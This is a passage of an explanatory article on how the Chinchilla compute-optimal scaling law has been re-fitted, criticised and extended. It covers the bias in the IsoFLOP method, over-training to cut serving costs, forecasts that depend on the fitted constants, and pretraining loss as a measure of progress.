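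The two studies disagree about how much of the gap is due to counting. Kaplan's raw estimate was 0.88, and correcting for batch size lowered it to 0.73. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the old warmup and the old way of counting, they got 0.717, close to the corrected figure. This suggests that counting and warmup together account for the difference between 0.73 and 0.50. Pearce and Song did not examine warmup, and their experiments were much smaller, so the three-part explanation from Porian and colleagues is better supported.

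The study by Porian and colleagues matters more for the Chinchilla result than any refit of DeepMind's data, because they found a ≈ 0.5 with new models and different text. However, their main budgets stop near 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of DeepMind's largest IsoFLOP budget. They also tuned their settings on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio. They think this unlikely, partly because the settings they tuned on RefinedWeb worked about as well on OpenWebText2. The study doesn't directly test the parametric loss law, since it relies on IsoFLOP curves, a method with biases of its own.

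### The ratio and the formula in other training runs

The recommendation to increase N and D in equal proportion has held up better than the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues found optima of 14 to 16 tokens per parameter for their tuned models on RefinedWeb. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports about 10 to 12 on two collections of web text. That ratio showed no significant trend as compute grew and was similar for several ways of selecting the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite DeepSeek for the finding that the optimal ratio is lower for higher-quality text.

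Hu and colleagues, however, found higher ratios than Chinchilla's when they applied Approach 3 to their own models in 2024, and they credited improvements in model design. Porian and colleagues doubt that explanation, because their own models had most of the same improvements and still gave results close to Chinchilla's. They also found a = 0.518 on OpenWebText2, where DeepSeek found 0.578, and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. A developer with new data and a new architecture would do well to measure the ratio again.

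The formula is serviceable but imperfect. Bryant and Liu fitted it to the runs in the reconstructed data that used less compute, then predicted the losses of the tenth that used the most compute. The typical error was about 2.3%, well above the 0.18% that reading losses from a colour scale could introduce.

One possible source of error is batch size, which the formula leaves out. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote only that they had chosen it by well-tested heuristics. Schaipp proposes a law with separate penalties for a small batch and for few training steps, and shows that with the best batch size for each D, the two penalties combine into a single power of D, as in the Chinchilla formula. If the batch size is poorly chosen, the penalties don't combine this way, and the fitted β partly reflects that choice. However, when Schaipp's law was fitted to two datasets, the estimated irreducible loss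 for one of them was about zero, which is impossible for real text.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, question a deeper assumption. Because the Chinchilla formula adds its two penalties, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. The team, at Meta, checked this on Farseer, a public set of 404 training runs, by estimating how the benefit of extra text changes with model size. The benefit was mostly greater for larger models. A formula that ignores this does well in the middle of the data and errs by several percent at the corners, where a model is very large for its training text or very small for it. Videau and colleagues propose

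L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

where k = 1 gives back the Chinchilla formula. They fitted both versions with an optimiser that repeatedly jumps away from a minimum and searches again, so early stopping is an unlikely cause of the difference. They also trained 134 models of their own, plus three larger ones to test the predictions. The Chinchilla formula missed the losses of those three by 5.2% on average, and the new one by 0.7%. On the largest Farseer models the gain was slight, with errors of 2.5% and 2.3%.

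The extra exponent does not change the formula for the optimal N and D, because the values that minimise the sum in brackets also minimise any positive power of it. But it does change the fitted constants, and therefore the recommended split. On the Farseer data, the Chinchilla formula predicts a nearly constant optimal ratio, whereas the new formula predicts one that falls as compute grows and follows the measured optima more closely. At the compute of the largest current models, the two recommendations differ by a factor of about 100, but both are extrapolations that no experiment has yet tested at that scale. The runs used for the Farseer fit stop at 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

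## What does the revised fit change for compute allocation and forecasting?

At a budget of 10^26 FLOP, about 170 times Gopher's and over 30,000 times the largest IsoFLOP budget in the Chinchilla paper, the published and revised fits recommend very different models:

| | Published fit (unrounded) | Revised fit |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal N | 0.42 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| Optimal D | 39 trillion | 16 trillion |
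| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 16 |
| Irreducible loss | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Predicted loss | 1.79 | 1.88 |

A developer who followed the published fit would train a model less than half as large as the revised fit recommends, on 2.4 times as much text. If the revised fit is right, that model would reach a loss of 1.883, against 1.880 for the revised optimum. At this scale, even a lot of extra compute lowers the loss only slightly, so a developer using the revised split could reach 1.883 with 77% of the compute. The published split would therefore waste about 23%.

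The revised fit is uncertain when extrapolated far beyond the data. Besiroglu and colleagues find it consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. At 10^26 FLOP, that range runs from a model with 2.0 trillion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens to one with 0.65 trillion parameters trained on 26 trillion tokens.

A wrong guess wastes less compute than this spread suggests, because loss changes little near the optimum. With exponents like the revised ones, a developer who planned for 16 tokens per parameter would waste roughly 16% of the compute if the true optimum were 4, and 7% if it were 40. In a run of this size, that is still enough compute for many smaller runs, which could narrow the range first. Within the range, a developer can reasonably choose on practical grounds, such as a shortage of text, which favours a larger model, or a large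 number of expected users, which favours a smaller one.

### Bias in the IsoFLOP method

Part of Epoch AI's case for the revised fit is that it agrees with Approaches 1 and 2. Czech and colleagues weaken that argument by showing that Approach 2 can miss the optimum even on noise-free data.

Approach 2 fits a parabola to each IsoFLOP curve. A parabola is symmetric about its lowest point, but the curve usually isn't. To the left of the optimum, models are too small, and the loss rises at a rate that depends on α. To the right, they are trained on too little text, and the rate depends on β. If α and β differ, one side is steeper, and the lowest point of the fitted parabola shifts towards the gentler side.

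If the team tests the same range of sizes around the optimum at every budget, this shift is the same percentage each time. The allocation exponents are then correct, but every recommended model size is wrong by the same factor. With the rounded published constants, testing models from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimal size leads the team to recommend about 5% too little text, and testing from half to twice the optimal size reduces the error to 0.3%. When α is three times β, the wider range gives an error of 23%.

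A separate error arises when researchers test model sizes that lie mostly on one side of the optimum, which they don't know in advance. If the tested sizes are further off-center at larger compute budgets, the fitted exponents are wrong too, and the error grows with extrapolation.

Czech and colleagues tested this on IsoFLOP data they digitised from Meta's Llama 3 report. Their Approach 2 fit reproduced Meta's exponent for data, 0.537. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the optimal token count was about 60% higher under Approach 2 than under Approach 3 on the same data. If Approach 3 is right, using the Approach 2 allocation wastes 6.5% of the compute budget.

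Unequal exponents cannot explain most of this error, because α and β are nearly equal for Llama 3. In a simulation with those exponents and deliberately misplaced runs, the waste was only 0.2%. The error came mainly from the experimental design, since nearly all of the 6.5% disappeared when the team removed off-centre points and budgets whose curves were too flat to show a clear minimum.

The team's alternative makes Approach 3 easier to carry out. For any given α and β, the parametric loss law is linear in E, A and B, so least squares gives their best values directly, and the computer has to search over only α and β. This avoids the long, nearly flat valley in which DeepMind's optimiser stopped early. In one example, the misfit curved 3.5 × 10^11 times as sharply in the steepest direction as in the flattest when the search covered all five constants, but only about 11 times as sharply when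 it covered just α and β.

Czech and colleagues also compared the methods on noisy artificial data with very unequal exponents and misplaced runs. The largest error in the exponent a was 716% for Approach 2, 44% for Approach 3 with DeepMind's formulation, and 34% for the new method.

On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, Approaches 2 and 3 differed enough to waste 37.9% of Gopher's compute budget, or 12.5% after the team filtered the runs. Approach 2 is therefore a poor check on Epoch AI's fit. Approach 1 doesn't fit parabolas, so it still supports Epoch AI's result.

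But the comparison also raises doubts about the revised fit, because its estimate near 20 tokens per parameter depends partly on which runs are included. To check their software, Czech and colleagues fitted the law to 217 reconstructed runs below 10^21 FLOP and got values of a between 0.557 and 0.567, depending on how they measured misfit. Their constants imply six to eight tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget, compared with 18 for the revised fit and about 6 for Epoch AI's fit with the five outliers included.

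### Over-training and the cost of serving users

Serving a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a developer who expects to serve S tokens needs 6ND + 2NS FLOP for training and serving together. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) used the published fit in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* to find the N and D that reach a given loss with the least total compute.

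At that minimum, the condition for the optimal split gains one factor:

αA/N^α = (1 + S/3D) βB/D^β

If S is zero, this is the ordinary compute-optimal condition. As S grows, the penalty for limited size must grow relative to the penalty for limited data, so the optimal model is smaller and trained on more text.

In one example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants to match the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. They recommend training a model with 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times as much text, which cuts total compute by 28%. The cost savings can differ because chips usually run much less efficiently when generating text than when training a model.

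The revised constants strengthen the case for over-training in this example. They give a model with about 11.6 billion parameters, trained on more than four times as much text as the compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model, and a compute saving of about 43%. The saving is larger because the revised fit gives only 0.58 trillion training tokens at 30 billion parameters, against 1.7 trillion in the published fit. Training the 30-billion-parameter model then accounts for about 15% of total compute instead of a third, so switching to a model that needs less compute to run saves more. The two calculations don't have exactly the same target loss, because each law predicts a different loss for the 30-billion-parameter model.

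Sardana and colleagues cite Epoch AI's re-analysis in the 2024 version of their paper but keep DeepMind's constants in their cost analysis. They also fit the law separately to 47 new models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling up to the highest ratio, which only the smallest model reached.

The fitted constants depended heavily on which of the 47 models the team included. Fitting only the runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter gave an α of 0.08 and a β of 0.13, while fitting all the runs gave 0.18 and 0.24. Fits to runs with lower ratios overestimated the benefit of extra text at higher ratios, and no version of the formula fitted the smallest model's longest runs well. Over-training works, but the law probably overestimates the savings at extreme ratios.

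Developers already train their smaller models on far more tokens than is compute-optimal. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. The 405-billion-parameter version had about 39 per parameter, judging from its compute budget. Czech and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern across the industry, with developers deliberately over-training small and medium-sized production models while the largest models in frontier families are often still close to compute-optimal. An error in the optimal ratio therefore matters most for the largest models, where it also wastes the most money.

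### Forecasts built on the published fit

Besiroglu and colleagues warn that many results based on the published constants may need revision. Their list includes the design of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model, and *chinchilla's wild implications*, a popular blog post by nostalgebraist. Epoch AI's own researchers had used the constants to predict benchmark scores, weigh training costs against serving costs, and estimate how much compute automating research would take.

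Nostalgebraist's post used the constants to argue that developers might be running out of data. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the unrounded published fit gives penalties of 0.142 for limited data and 0.085 for limited size, so unlimited text would help much more than unlimited parameters. The rounded constants widen the gap, to 0.163 and 0.083. With the revised fit, the penalties are 0.075 for data and 0.081 for size, so text is no longer the tighter constraint.

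Text can still run short, since the optimal number of training tokens grows with compute under both fits. But this would happen at a higher level of compute under the revised fit, which reaches 39 trillion tokens at about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 10^26 FLOP under the published one. Epoch AI, citing nostalgebraist's argument as background, projected that high-quality text would run out around 2024 and low-quality text between 2032 and 2040. Those dates assumed that trends in data use would continue and that nobody would find major ways to use data more efficiently, assumptions the researchers called unrealistic.

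The forecast about automated research depends more directly on the constants. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to set an upper bound on the compute needed to automate a task. They reasoned that a model has reached human level if an expert cannot tell its work from a person's over a long stretch of output. If E is the true unpredictability of human text, the gap between a model's loss and E is the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge. With a gap of 0.01, the judge needs about 220 tokens to be 90% sure which text is human.

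Epoch AI built an interactive forecast on this method. Its median assumption is that human judges need about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge. For a gap of 0.01, that is about 12,000 tokens, or roughly two scientific papers. Reaching that gap would take about 3 × 10^32 FLOP under the unrounded published fit and about 3 × 10^30 FLOP under the revised fit.

A hundredfold reduction would bring the forecast dates forward, but the new figure is hardly more reliable than the old one. The standard error of E in the revised fit is 0.03, three times that gap, and both figures lie many orders of magnitude beyond the range of DeepMind's experiments.

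Epoch AI's forecast page still uses DeepMind's rounded constants and lists A as 306, apparently a misprint for 406. Its update log ends in March 2024, a month before the re-analysis. The page gives a 57% chance that AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution will arrive by 2030. That probability also depends on investment, hardware and algorithmic progress, so the revised constants alone would not shift it in proportion to the compute.

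### Repeated text and later training

The Chinchilla formula for loss assumes that every training token is new. A developer with more compute than fresh text has to repeat some of the text, which changes the best split. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) at the company Q Labs studied this case by training models repeatedly on fixed datasets. They extended the formula with terms for overfitting, which repetition makes worse, and for the benefit of averaging several models' predictions.

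The 20-to-1 rule is a poor guide for developers who have run out of fresh text. For a fixed dataset of 5 trillion tokens, it gives 250 billion parameters however much compute is available. Under the Q Labs law, the number of parameters keeps rising with compute, reaching about 7,000 times that figure at 10^29 FLOP, counting all the averaged models together. Larger models needed much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and limits overfitting. The team's rules for such settings stayed close to optimal at 16 times the compute used to fit them, but 10^29 FLOP is a far longer extrapolation.

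A forecast of loss also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers his company's loss curve useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he notes that the curve leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code.

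*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A forecast based on pretraining loss would have missed that progress.

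*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A Chinchilla-style law with fixed constants would predict this change only if compute had suddenly started growing much faster. Better data or model designs could also cause it, but they would change the constants. The losses were measured on a small set of OpenAI's own code, so their absolute values are not comparable with DeepMind's, and some of the apparent acceleration may be an artefact of the test data.
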